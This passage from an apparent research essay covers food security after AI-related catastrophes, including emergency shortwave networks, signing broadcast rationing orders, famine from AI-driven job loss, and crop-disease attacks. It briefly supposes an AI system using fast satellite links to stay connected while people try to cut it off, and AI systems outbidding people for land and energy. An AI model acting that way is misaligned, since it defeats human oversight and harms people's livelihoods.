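Amateur radio operators already have much of the necessary equipment and skill. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that there are around 3 million operators worldwide and that about half could have shortwave stations. About 800,000 of them are in the United States, so coverage is thin in many of the countries where hunger would be worst. When Hurricane Helene cut phone service in western North Carolina in 2024, amateurs used a mountain-top relay station to pass on requests for help and news of missing people.

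Broadcast radio reaches the most people for the least effort, since one transmitter can serve millions of cheap receivers. Most cars have a radio, and many Spaniards followed the news on car and battery-powered radios during the blackout of April 2025. The SWLing Post, a radio hobby blog, says most families also have a battery-operated portable radio, though that may no longer be true. Listeners can't reply, however, and hackers can hijack a station through its computer systems. In 2013 hackers used default passwords to get into the emergency-alert equipment of several American television stations and broadcast a warning about zombies.

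Satellite phones work almost anywhere with a view of the sky, as long as the operator's satellites and ground stations still work. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed an emergency satellite, costing about $300,000, that would send text to ordinary mobile phones. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, objected that roughly a third of such small satellites never make contact after launch. After a nuclear war, many ground stations would be out of action and the orbit would be more radioactive. A defender of the project replied that the team had already built a test satellite and paid for its launch for about $230,000, not counting much of the labour. The team planned to build ten, keeping some in orbit and some with launch companies. But the defender agreed that even a modest group of satellites would cost closer to $10 million, and the objection about operating them after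 a war remains strong.

Mesh networks pass a message from one small radio to the next until it reaches the recipient. TFSR's *Signals Rising* (2025) describes a version in which the user writes a message on a phone, which passes it by Bluetooth to a cheap, low-power radio that encrypts and sends it. Each relay takes up airtime on a shared channel, so a mesh suits a town better than a country. Larger mesh networks also exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2025) reports that mesh networks helped emergency crews communicate in lower Manhattan after the 11 September 2001 attacks disabled the main equipment there.

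Couriers are slow to arrive but can carry a lot of data. A cyclist with a memory card can deliver more in an afternoon than a 300-bit-per-second shortwave link could send in a year.

| Option | Range | Data rate | Power | Depends on internet or one company? | Effect of an electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave | Nearby towns to other continents | Hundreds to a few thousand bits per second | About 100 watts to transmit; kilowatts for a broadcaster | Neither | Unplugged sets should survive; signals may fail for hours |
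| Amateur networks | A city through a relay; the world by shortwave | Voice, or about 1,000 bits per second | 5 to 100 watts | Neither, though some email links use the internet | As for shortwave; relays left plugged in are at risk |
| AM broadcast radio | 100 kilometres or so by day, more at night | Voice, one way | Kilowatts to transmit; under 1 watt to listen | Sometimes the internet, between studio and mast | Transmitters at risk; small battery sets likelier to survive |
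| Satellite phone | Nearly worldwide | Voice and a few thousand bits per second | A few watts | One company | Ground stations and satellites at risk |
| Satellite internet | Nearly worldwide | Often 100 million bits per second or more | 25 to 100 watts | Usually one company, and the internet beyond it | As for satellite phones |
| Local mesh | 1 to 10 kilometres per relay | About 1,000 bits per second | Under 1 watt | Neither | Small units switched off may survive |
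| Courier | 40 kilometres a day on foot | Very high, after a long delay | Food or fuel | Neither | None, except on modern vehicles |

(These are typical magnitudes. The effects of a pulse are the least certain entries, since they depend on its strength and on what each device is connected to.)

All the electronic options need backup power, but most need so little that a solar panel and a car battery would do. Shortwave's drawback is that it is slow, whereas fast satellite links could also help an AI system stay connected when people were trying to cut it off.

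### The $5 million radio plan

Denkenberger and colleagues propose a network called RECUR (Retaining Civilization Using Radio). Ten large stations with backup power would transmit across oceans. Another 4,000 sites would each have a one-way receiver with backup power, which local people could connect to a laptop and printer. The estimated cost is $5 million, within a larger programme of about $30 million that includes written instructions and government plans. In an earlier version of the paper, they list a computer virus built with AI among the disasters the proposal should cover.

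The first message would tell people that a plan exists and they need not panic. Next would come instructions for clean water, shelter and food. Later messages would explain how to make hand tools and hitch cars to cattle or horses. The two-way stations would also help governments learn whether a blackout was local or global, so they could decide whether to wait for help or start moving people out of the cities. People with only small receivers could not reply. Denkenberger and colleagues expect two-way contact to grow over the following months as people find undamaged radios and generators, and they expect horses and signalling mirrors to cover some of the gaps.

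Unpublished mapping work reportedly found that 80% of the world's people live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's travel without an engine. With 4,000 receivers, that comes to about 1.6 million people per receiver. Most people would get the message from a printed sheet or from somebody who had read one, so the radio network and leaflets would work together. Morgan Rivers of ALLFED argues that adding a shortwave network to leaflet distribution would help a great deal, at potentially little extra cost.

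The $5 million estimate looks low. Spending it all on receivers would allow $1,250 for each one, including backup power, but the same budget also has to cover the ten large stations. The sets must stay disconnected from the grid to survive a pulse, and Denkenberger and colleagues expect the equipment to last 20 to 25 years with regular tests. Radios from the 1960s still work, but a laptop battery and most printer ink would not work after 20 years in storage. Even at several times the estimate, the network would cost little compared with hardening power grids.

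Some of the backup radio equipment may already exist. Denkenberger and colleagues leave amateur stations out of their calculation and recommend finding out how many radios and power sources people keep unplugged. International broadcasters could also help. In 2014, several used their existing stations and services in a trial of shortwave programmes for disaster relief, the SWLing Post reported at the time.

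RECUR is designed mainly for when networks fail, and the main text of the paper does not explain how a town would know that a message was genuine. Receivers that are never connected to the internet would be hard to hack remotely, but an attacker with a powerful transmitter could imitate one of the ten stations or drown it out. Bloom considers it an advantage of shortwave that listeners can rarely tell where a transmission comes from, but this would be just as useful to a forger.

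### Checking a message without the internet

The simplest check is a list of secret codes that the government hands out before a crisis. The sender reads out the code for the day, and the town compares it with the one in a sealed envelope. This needs only paper, but anyone who hears the code can attach it to a different order the same day. Also, if 1,000 towns hold the same list, a thief needs to steal only one copy to have the codes for all of them. Giving each town its own codes solves the theft problem, but at five seconds per code, an announcer would need 83 minutes to read them all.

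A digital signature avoids both weaknesses. The government keeps a secret number, called a private key, and gives every town a matching public key in advance. Software combines the private key with the exact text of the order to produce a signature. An offline laptop in the town can then use the public key to check the signature against the text, and the check fails if a single character has changed. A forger who steals a town's public key cannot use it to sign a false order. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long and would add less than two seconds to a transmission at 300 bits per second.

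However, the public key must arrive by a trusted route, ideally by hand. If a town accepts a new key from the same broadcast it is trying to check, a forger can supply one. Someone could also replay an old order with its genuine signature. Expiry dates help, but the Telstra failure shows how much trouble a wrong date can cause when machines rely on it, so each order should also have a serial number that a clerk can check against the last one.

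Under a call-back rule, whoever receives an unusual order contacts the sender on a number or frequency they already had, never on one given in the message. This defeats most telephone impostors, but it needs a two-way link and an accurate contact list. iTnews' *Telstra explains why Triple Zero transfers failed* describes an earlier 90-minute failure in which operators had to transfer emergency calls by hand. Telstra had stored the wrong backup numbers for eight emergency services, 148 transfers failed, and a man died of a cardiac arrest. A contact list that nobody tests before a disaster will probably contain similar errors.

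Radio operators still know their regular contacts by ear, but AI has made voices an unreliable way to confirm identity. Some tools can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, and hours of politicians' speech are online. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. Shortwave radio would make such a fake harder to detect, because the narrow channel removes much of the detail that might reveal it. Two people who have met can still agree on a private question and answer to confirm each other's identity, provided that neither has typed them into a phone.

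### A rationing order for 1,000 towns

Suppose a government has to cut the daily ration in 1,000 towns starting next Monday. It has already given each town a shortwave receiver, a printer, and a laptop that has never been online and holds the public keys.

1. Officials write the order in 1,200 characters. It has serial number 41, states that it replaces order 40, and gives the ration in grams and the dates on which it begins and ends.
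2. Two officials in different cities sign it with separate private keys, so that a thief would need both. The signatures add 128 bytes.
3. The station transmits the order. Text and signatures come to 10,624 bits, and extra data for correcting errors doubles that. At 300 bits per second, each transmission takes about 71 seconds.
4. In each town, the laptop checks both signatures. A clerk checks the serial number, prints the order and puts it up at the town hall.
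5. Towns that received the order pass copies to neighbours that did not, by mesh radio or bicycle.

Step 5 works even if nobody trusts the cyclist. The memory card holds both the text and its signatures, so the next town can check the copy as easily as the original broadcast.

If each transmission reaches a given town with a probability of 60%, the first will miss about 400 of the 1,000 towns. With independent failures, the number still without the order after n transmissions is

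1,000 × 0.4ⁿ

which is about 10 after five transmissions and fewer than one after eight. Real failures would not be independent. A town with a broken receiver will miss all eight, and a disturbed ionosphere could silence a whole region for a day. Repeating the broadcast on different frequencies at different hours would help with the second problem, and only a courier or a spare set would help with the first.

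Finding out which towns have received the order takes longer than sending it. If 1,000 towns each had a transmitter and needed two minutes to reply on one shared channel, the replies would take 33 hours. Twenty regional stations on separate frequencies, each covering 50 towns, could collect them in 100 minutes.

Suppose an attacker uses a clone of the president's voice to broadcast a fake order 42, which closes the grain stores. The laptops would reject it at once, but thousands of residents might hear it on their own radios and arrive at the store before the clerk could tell them it was fake. The government would need to teach people beforehand that no change to the ration counts until it is posted at the town hall. An attacker who can't forge an order might jam the frequency instead, so the plan must also cover periods when no orders get through. The safest rule is probably to keep following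 the last genuine order until its end date, then switch to a printed default ration.

Governments would find some of this awkward to arrange. Before a disaster, they would have to decide whose signatures count if the capital is gone, and give towns those officials' public keys. Towns would also need a spare set of public keys in a sealed envelope, in case someone steals the private keys that match the first set.

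Signatures also can't protect a town from an honest mistake. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert through the official system and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The false alert would have passed any signature check. The second official in step 2 should therefore work from separate information on food stocks, because two people who rely on the same falsified figures would sign the same wrong order.

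## An economic collapse caused by AI while crops still grow

People can starve near full grain stores if they have no money, or if banks and traders stop doing business. AI could cause this by replacing workers, by setting off a financial crash, or by letting its owners outbid everyone else for land and energy. Harvests would be normal at first in all of these cases, so most foods designed to replace crops in a nuclear winter would not be needed. The most useful preparations would get existing food to people who can't buy it.

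### How people starve when there is enough food

The economist Amartya Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, set out the best-known explanation. People get food by growing it, buying it, or receiving it from relatives or the state. Sen calls everything a person can legally obtain in these ways their entitlement, and people starve when it doesn't include enough food. For someone who depends on the market, his condition comes down to this:

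value of what the person can sell + benefits < lowest cost of enough food

A failed harvest raises food prices, but people can also starve at ordinary prices if they have only their labour to sell and no employer wants it.

Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 3 million people. He estimates that Bengal had about 9% more grain per person that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. But war spending had made some people richer, and the wholesale price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. In Birbhum district, a labourer's daily wage in May 1943 bought a quarter of the rice it had bought in December 1941. Across rural Bengal, 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute during the famine, compared with 1.3% of families who farmed their own land or kept a share of the crop. In Calcutta, employers and the government guaranteed food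 to more than a million workers.

Sen calls the Bengal famine a boom famine, because some people went hungry as a result of others' prosperity. An AI boom could have the same effect if it made a minority much richer while wages collapsed. Osmani, another economist, notes that Sen also found famines elsewhere in Asia and in Africa that happened without a fall in food supply.

Historians still dispute the Bengal case. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, points out that even a normal rice harvest there provided less than 2,000 kilocalories a day per adult man. In February 1943 a provincial minister put rice production at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million. A later search for hoarded grain found only 100,000 tons in large stocks. The British war cabinet nevertheless blamed hoarding and refused to divert enough ships to bring in food.

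If Sen is right, money or ration cards could have saved most of the victims. If Bengal was short of rice, it also needed imports, which officials delayed by insisting that there was enough rice. A government facing hunger during an economic collapse should therefore find out how much grain it has before relying on cash payments.

### Two households and one harvest

Suppose a town has 40 kilograms of grain a week for two households of four people each. Each household needs about 17 kilograms to provide 2,100 kilocalories per person a day. One household owns shares in AI companies, and the other lives on an accountant's salary. Each spends $20 a week on grain, so the price is $1 a kilogram.

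Then AI takes over the accountant's work. The accountant's household can now spend only $10 a week, from its savings. The shareholders have become richer and spend $50, mostly on grain-fed meat and fuel made from grain. The harvest hasn't changed, but the price rises to $1.50 a kilogram.

| | Before the job loss | After it | With 10 kg of extra food | With $15.50 moved to the accountant's household |
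|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain for sale | 40 kg | 40 kg | 50 kg | 40 kg |
| Price per kilogram | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| Shareholders get | 20 kg | 33.3 kg | 41.7 kg | 23 kg |
| Accountant's household gets | 20 kg | 6.7 kg | 8.3 kg | 17 kg |

A new food factory that raised supply by a quarter would leave the accountant's household with half the food it needs. The town would need 102 kilograms a week, more than two and a half times its harvest, to feed that household through extra supply alone. In reality, the shareholders' demand would level off sooner, so extra food would help somewhat more than calculated here. A weekly tax and transfer of $15.50 would feed the household immediately.

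If the government printed the money instead of taxing the shareholders, it would have to hand over about $27 a week, because the extra spending would push up the price. Sen recounts that Thomas Malthus argued similarly in 1800 that parish payments to the English poor had raised the price of wheat. The objection is much stronger in a real shortage. The two households need 34 kilograms between them, so if the harvest were only 30, no payment could feed both.

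### Mass loss of wages

Most people in rich countries buy their food with wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues report in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century. If AI replaced human workers, much of that money would go to the owners of AI instead. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, so workers could move to other ones, but AI could compete for almost all mental work at once. Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that there may be no harder mental tasks left for people to move up to.

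Unemployment benefits would protect people at first. Sen credits social security, rather than average wealth, with preventing famine in Britain and the United States. But many benefit systems rely heavily on wage taxes, so their income would fall just as claims rose. Governments could tax AI profits instead. Carvalho worries that they might not want to, because political and business leaders have always needed other people as workers and soldiers. If machines filled those roles, leaders would have less reason to support a basic income or public schools. He presents this as an unlikely extreme.

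*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that chain, by meeting people's basic needs. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that unemployment could interact with other harms from AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and greatly increase the total damage. For instance, a government might have the money for benefits but lose the computer system that pays them. Bales presents this as a plausible danger, not a forecast.

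Conditions in late 2026 were nowhere near such a collapse. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

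These figures are reassuring about the present but are weak evidence about what comes later. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. The amount of food an ordinary wage can buy might be a useful warning sign. In Birbhum, that amount had fallen by 62% by November 1942, when starvation deaths were still rare. It then recovered for three months before falling further, so a government watching only this measure could have relaxed too early.

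### A crash that stops payments and trade

A financial crash could interrupt food supplies even if most people kept their jobs. A grain exporter often wants a bank's promise of payment before a ship sails. If banks stop trusting one another's promises, the grain stays in port. AI could cause such a crash if many automated trading systems sold the same assets at once, if attackers used AI to corrupt bank records, or if investors suddenly lost confidence in AI companies that had borrowed heavily.

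Supply chains can also fail when food, money and lorries are all available. In June 2025, a cyberattack on United Natural Foods, a large American grocery distributor, disrupted its ordering systems and left shelves empty at Whole Foods and other shops. Paper order forms and printed customer lists would be a cheap backup if staff practised using them.

ALLFED has modelled how an economic loss spreads from country to country. Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025), in *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, treat world trade as a network, and their model works as follows:

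1. Each country has a capacity, equal to its gross domestic product (GDP) plus the size of its trade surplus or deficit.
2. A country that loses a share ξ of its capacity cuts its trade by the same share and passes a loss to each trading partner.
3. The partner's loss is ν × T(ξ; α), where ν is the value of their trade, T is a function that converts one country's loss into another's, and α is the only number the researchers can adjust.
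4. That partner passes losses to its own partners. It can also pass some of the loss back to the country it came from, but only once and at the reduced level of trade.

The researchers chose α to fit the recession of 2007–2009, and the model then explained about two-thirds of the variation in losses between countries. They used it to study a war in which India and Pakistan each lost 37.5% of their capacity. The direct loss of $1.74 trillion would grow to about $4.4 trillion worldwide. If other countries could move all their trade with India and Pakistan to new partners, the loss would not spread. This result follows from the model's assumption that losses travel only through trade, but it illustrates the value of having several suppliers.

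The results give a rough idea of the size of a worldwide crash, but they are a poor guide to hunger because the model contains no grain or food prices. It also has no banks, and no country in it can gain from a crisis or escape unharmed. Gajewski and colleagues assumed how losses spread rather than deriving it from economic theory. They did not simulate a crash caused by AI, and to do so they would first need to estimate the initial loss from other evidence.

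Another of their examples shows why GDP can mislead. They estimate that a nuclear war killing 57 million people in India and Pakistan would cost the world $812 billion, or less than 1% of global output. A 1% fall in GDP could mean slightly smaller profits for large companies or starvation for millions of the poorest people.

### Being outbid for land, energy and water

Kulveit and colleagues' main concern is a gradual loss of human influence, without a crash or an attack. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps thanks to a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI systems, or the companies running them, could outbid farmers and families for land, energy and raw materials because they could earn more from them. Irrigation water could become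 scarce in the same way if data centres needed it for cooling. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on if serving AI became more profitable.

This kind of competition already exists on a small scale. American farmers can often earn several times the usual rent by leasing their fields for solar panels, and owners of petrol cars indirectly compete with poor families for maize. But data centres take up a tiny share of the world's land, and governments can still restrict what people build on farmland.

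*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for all assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, people would have more time to change taxes, property law and planning rules. The assumption looked reasonable in late 2026, when AI abilities were still improving quickly. But the scenarios also require governments to do little for years while food becomes steadily less affordable, and voters have often removed governments over much smaller price rises.

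Preparations for sudden disasters fit this case badly. A rationing plan needs someone to declare an emergency, but if food became 5% less affordable every year, no day would be the obvious one to declare it. After 14 years, a wage would buy about half as much food. Governments could solve this by writing the trigger into law. For example, benefits could rise automatically with the price of a basic diet, and rationing could begin once a set share of households could no longer afford one.

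### Cuba, Russia and Sri Lanka

Cuba in the early 1990s is the closest modern example of a country losing much of its food supply for economic reasons. It had imported about half of its food, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the US embargo together cut its foreign trade by 80%, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*. *Cuban epidemic neuropathy* reports that GDP had fallen by about 35% by 1992. Surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos, summarised in *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*, found that people's daily intake fell from 2,899 kilocalories in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993.

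*Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a review of earlier research, reports that Cuba's food imports fell by almost half. If imports had supplied half of the country's food, this drop would have cut the total by about a quarter. But the food energy available per person fell by about 40%, so Cuban farms must also have produced much less. They had lost imported fuel and fertiliser, so Cuba's crisis combined economic collapse with the physical losses described earlier for a long blackout.

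Cubans lost weight but did not suffer a mass famine. Every household already had a ration book and the government had shops to supply the rations, so it could share out the remaining food. People also grew vegetables in cities, and in 1994 the government let farmers sell surplus food at market prices. The diet still lacked vitamins, especially B vitamins. More than 50,000 people developed nerve damage, and many of them lost some of their sight. Vitamin tablets cost less to store than food, so a national reserve of them would be worth having.

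Russia's economy shrank by about 40% during the 1990s. Many employers paid wages months late or in goods, and by 1998 roughly half of industrial sales were by barter. Meat consumption fell from about 75 kilograms per person in 1990 to 45 kilograms in 2000, but people ate about as much bread as before. Farmers had halved the cattle herd, so the country needed far less grain for feed. This was an unplanned version of the measure that provides the most calories in plans for nuclear winter. Families also grew most of the country's potatoes on small plots. Life expectancy fell sharply, but alcohol and heart disease were much larger causes than hunger.

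Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022. Its rice harvest had already fallen because the government banned chemical fertiliser imports in 2021. Food prices in Colombo rose by about 95% in the year to September 2022, and the World Food Programme estimated that around 6 million people, more than a quarter of the population, lacked secure access to food. Indian credit paid for food, fuel and medicine. The government rationed fuel with a code that drivers could show on a phone or a printed sheet, which shortened the queues.

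In all three countries, people survived on existing staple foods, and their governments could still organise or negotiate some relief. None needed protein from gas-fed bacteria. But each country could trade with a functioning world economy, and a global crash would make outside help much harder to find.

### Which preparations help

| Measure | Mass loss of wages | Financial crash | Being outbid |
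|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments to households | Large benefit | Useful if shops and payments work | Useful if payments rise with food prices |
| Rationing and public distribution | Large benefit | Large benefit | Useful, but needs a legal trigger |
| Notes, coins and offline card payments | Little benefit | Large benefit | None |
| Trade agreements with guaranteed credit | Little benefit | Large benefit | Little benefit |
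| Grain reserves | Some benefit if given away | Buy months | Little benefit |
| Protection for farmland and water rights | Little benefit | Little benefit | Large benefit |
| Low-technology foods | Help people who grow their own | Replace some imports | Need land that others want |
| Industrial foods | Little benefit | May replace some imports | Compete for the same energy |

Cash payments are the simplest response to lost wages, because people can keep buying food from normal shops. Public food distribution takes longer to set up but also works when prices are rising quickly. India already gives about 800 million people 5 kilograms of free grain each a month, which provides nearly 600 kilocalories a day, a little over a quarter of what a person needs. It could respond to a collapse by expanding this system. A country without one would have to find warehouses and shops and draw up lists of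 recipients during the crisis.

Rationing works better if it doesn't depend on a live computer system. During the Second World War, British officials ran rationing with paper lists and coupons. Families registered with particular shops, which received supplies according to their number of registered customers. By contrast, many Indian ration shops check fingerprints online, and failed connections have sometimes left people without grain. A printed list for each shop, updated every few months, would be a reasonable backup.

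Payments need a similar backup. Cash works in a blackout, but households and shops can use only what they already have. An offline card terminal stores each purchase and sends it to the bank later. Sweden's central bank set a target of making such payments possible for food, medicine and other essentials by July 2026. The shop may not be paid if the customer's account is empty, so banks usually limit the amount. If a government guaranteed $100 a week of food purchases for each of 10 million households, it would risk at most $1 billion a week.

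Offline payment technology helps when a connection fails, but not when a bank goes bankrupt. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people paid with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. This would be harder in a large city, and harder still if people doubted that the banks would ever reopen. In that case the government would have to honour small payments itself or switch to ration coupons.

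Trade agreements made for nuclear winter are mainly meant to prevent export bans. To help in a financial crash, they would also need to guarantee payment. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, promised to support $250 billion of trade finance over two years. A smaller, permanent arrangement for grain, in which central banks promise to pay exporters if commercial banks fail, would help an importing country that suddenly lost its credit.

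New foods help only if they cost less than the staples people can no longer afford, or if they replace imports that a country can't pay for. They are far from meeting the first condition. ALLFED compared 12 ways of making food from carbon dioxide and found that synthetic fats and one kind of bacterial protein were approaching the cost of butter, egg and whey powders, which are expensive sources of calories. Synthetic carbohydrates were not yet viable. The best methods turned slightly more than 10% of the energy they used into food. At 10%, a daily diet of 2,100 kilocalories (2.4 kilowatt-hours) would take about 24 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $2.40 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same calories in wheat cost about 15 cents wholesale.

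If AI companies were bidding up electricity prices, these foods would become even less affordable. Seaweed and microbial foods are more promising as sources of nutrients than of calories. ALLFED also describes a study of cheap diets for poorer countries during global shocks, which found likely shortages of calcium, iodine and vitamin B12 and recommended adding nutrients to ordinary foods. Cuba's experience suggests this would also be worthwhile in an economic collapse.

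### Does local food still buy time?

Supporters of local food production could object that it would help in any collapse. A country that grows its own food doesn't need foreign credit to feed its people, and a family with its own potatoes can survive for a while without wages. Sen calls this trade-independent security and notes that small farmers may have it, while factory workers and landless labourers do not.

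The historical evidence partly supports the objection. Russian families with plots had food when employers failed to pay them, and Bengali farmers were much less likely to become destitute than the labourers who worked beside them. But those labourers also lived close to the rice fields, and rice still left the starving districts because buyers in Calcutta could pay more. Growing food nearby protects people who own it or have a right to a share of it. A protein factory on the edge of a town would do little for unemployed residents if its owners sold to the highest bidder.

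In a financial crash, the capacity to produce food locally is more valuable than a reserve. If a country imports half of its grain and loses half of those imports, as Cuba roughly did, it falls short by a quarter of its normal consumption. A reserve that could feed everyone for four months would fill that gap for 16. That is long enough to negotiate credit or harvest a larger crop, but not to outlast a crisis like Cuba's, which began to ease in 1995 and ended only after 2000. New farms and simple food factories would have to start producing before the reserve ran out.

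Local food helps least if people are losing their economic role permanently. Richer buyers would want the farmland, and families short of money would be under pressure to sell it. Secure food could still let people strike or protest for longer, but a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme case to farm cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Food reserves could keep people alive while they looked for a plan, but they would need to act while governments still depended on their votes, work and taxes.

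## An AI-assisted biological attack on crops or on the workforce

A biological attack could destroy the harvest or leave too few healthy people to gather and distribute it, whereas an economic collapse can leave people hungry even after a full harvest. If crops died, power stations and factories would still work, so foods made without farming would matter most. If people fell ill, protecting the workers who supply food, water and electricity would be the priority, and plans for nuclear winter contain little about that.

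ALLFED's *Protecting against vital worker shortages* argues that AI is making dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, but it does not estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Leading AI scientists have also warned about new biological weapons, which ALLFED takes to include crop diseases. Most of the defences would work equally well against a natural outbreak, so they are worth having even if AI adds little to the risk.

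### A disease of one crop

Most crop diseases attack one species or a few related ones. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop, because most American maize, though sold under many brands, shared a genetic trait that made it vulnerable. Seed companies went back to resistant lines, and the harvest recovered the following year.

The harm to people would depend on how a country uses the crop. Richards (2025) calculates in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that maize makes up about 49% of the calories US farms produce but only 3.6% of the calories Americans eat directly. If the whole crop failed, Americans would mainly lose meat, milk, eggs and ethanol. In much of eastern and southern Africa, where maize is the main staple, the same disease could cause famine unless other countries sent grain. Redirecting animal feed, rationing and keeping trade open would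 all help, as they would in a nuclear winter.

Farmers would also need seed that resists the disease, which nuclear-winter plans do not provide. In *Securing the future with agrobiodiversity*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies warns that crop diversity has declined faster in recent decades than ever before, and recommends genebanks, which store seeds of many varieties. But genebanks usually hold small samples. If a genebank had one kilogram of resistant wheat seed, and each harvest yielded 20 times the seed sown, six harvests would bring the supply to 64,000 tonnes, enough to sow about 0.2% of the world's wheat fields. Starting with 100 tonnes would make it possible to reach that amount nearly four seasons sooner.

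Crop relocation could increase the danger. If governments responded to a nuclear winter by planting a few hardy varieties of potato and rapeseed across the tropics, one disease could threaten much of the remaining harvest.

### If every plant died

Richards, who did the research while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether the United States could survive a complete loss of agriculture. The main scenario rests on these assumptions:

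- All crops die at once, and nobody can grow plants outdoors again.
- People cannot fish, hunt, raise new livestock or use wild plants. Some versions allow fishing or the use of wood.
- The disaster injures nobody and leaves infrastructure intact.
- The United States has to manage without foreign trade.

Richards chose the United States because it has large food stocks and varied industry. If it could not cope, probably no country could. The scenario is a deliberate worst case, and Richards does not think any particular threat is likely to cause it. But Richards also assumes, optimistically, that everyone stays healthy and that the government can immediately redirect almost all food to people.

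American food stocks would last about 22 months if the disaster struck in September, just before the maize and soya harvests. If it struck in December, the stored crops alone would last almost 70 months. Both figures assume that people eat 2,100 kilocalories a day, that consumers cut waste from about 33% to 13%, and that no edible crops go to animals or fuel.

Live animals would add only about 44 days of food in September. Freezers have enough room for the meat, but slaughterhouses would need about 214 days at their current rate to kill the pigs alone, and many animals would starve first. If boats could still catch fish, and paper mills and ethanol plants could turn wood into sugar, the September stocks would last about 26 months.

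### What could replace crops

Richards compared foods by calculating the resources needed to supply all of the country's calories from each one alone. Nobody could live on such a diet, but the comparison shows which materials and energy would run short.

| Food | What the United States would need each year |
|---|---|
| Crops under lamps | About 7 times its current electricity production |
| Crops in greenhouses with filtered air | About 125% of its electricity production |
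| Algae under lamps | About 1.7 times its electricity production |
| Algae in clear tubes outdoors | Under 20% of its electricity, but about 35 times its potassium production |
| Sugar made from carbon dioxide | Roughly twice its electricity production, at realistic efficiency |
| Fat made from natural gas | About 7% of its gas, a new source of glycerol and twice as much chlorine |
| Bacteria fed on methanol | About 20 times its methanol production |
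| Bacteria fed on hydrogen and carbon dioxide | About 3 times its hydrogen production |
| Bacteria fed on natural gas | About 16% of its gas and 6% of its electricity |

If every plant died, bacteria fed on natural gas would have to supply most of the food. They are clearly the best option because the United States already produces enough of everything they need, and its gas reserves could support this diet for more than five centuries. The bacteria would be almost useless in a long blackout and only one food among several in a nuclear winter.

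The low-technology foods would fare much worse. Moving crops to the tropics, making leaf protein and feeding cattle on grass all depend on living plants. Simple greenhouses rely on outside air, which could carry the disease in.

Gas-fed bacteria do not provide complete nutrition. If wood were available, sugar made from it could supply about a third of the calories before the diet contained too little fat. Fungi grown on that sugar could add some vitamins and essential fatty acids. Richards notes that the effects of eating such foods for years are uncertain, so feeding trials would be worth doing before anyone had to rely on these foods.

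### Building 700 factories before the food runs out

The country would need about 73 million tonnes of dried bacteria a year. Building the more than 700 plants to produce it would cost about $530 billion, or 1.9% of GDP, and the equipment would take about half of a year's stainless steel production. Richards cites American carmakers as evidence that industry can change quickly. They received an order for warplanes worth 0.7% of GDP in 1940 and filled it within a year. A Ford car-parts plant also made 50,000 ventilators in the first five months of the COVID-19 pandemic, although a ventilator is far simpler than a fermentation plant.

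Construction time is the hardest problem. Synonym Bio, which helps finance and develop biological factories, used suppliers' delivery times to estimate that the first plant would normally take almost 50 months and a later one about 42. Richards estimates that emergency measures could cut these times to about 29 and 22 months. ALLFED's *High tech solutions* gives about two years for large food factories, or perhaps 7 to 8 months with fast construction. Richards' estimates look more reliable because they start from quotes for this kind of equipment, but they may still be too low if 700 sites order the same tanks at once.

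After a disaster in September, first-of-a-kind plants built in 29 months would open about 7 months after the stocks ran out. The government could make 22 months of food last all 29 months by cutting the ration to about 1,600 kilocalories a day. Adding fish and wood sugar could raise the ration to about 1,900, close to what people in Havana and Cienfuegos ate in 1993. Building a few plants beforehand could shorten construction by more than 6 months, removing most of the gap. After a disaster in December, even the normal 50-month schedule would be fast enough.

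Richards concludes that at least some countries might be able to feed themselves after such a disaster, but they would have very little room for error if it came at the worst time. Richards recommends designing factories, building pilot plants, developing more nutritious strains of bacteria and enlarging food reserves. ALLFED researchers, including David Denkenberger, reviewed drafts of the paper, so its conclusion is not fully independent of the nuclear-winter literature.

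The outlook for most other countries is much worse. Even with rationing, the world's six months of food stocks would probably not last the roughly two years needed to build the factories. Countries without natural gas would also have to import either the gas or the finished food. The paper therefore gives reason to hope that some industrial societies could survive, but not to expect that most people worldwide would.

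### Food from water

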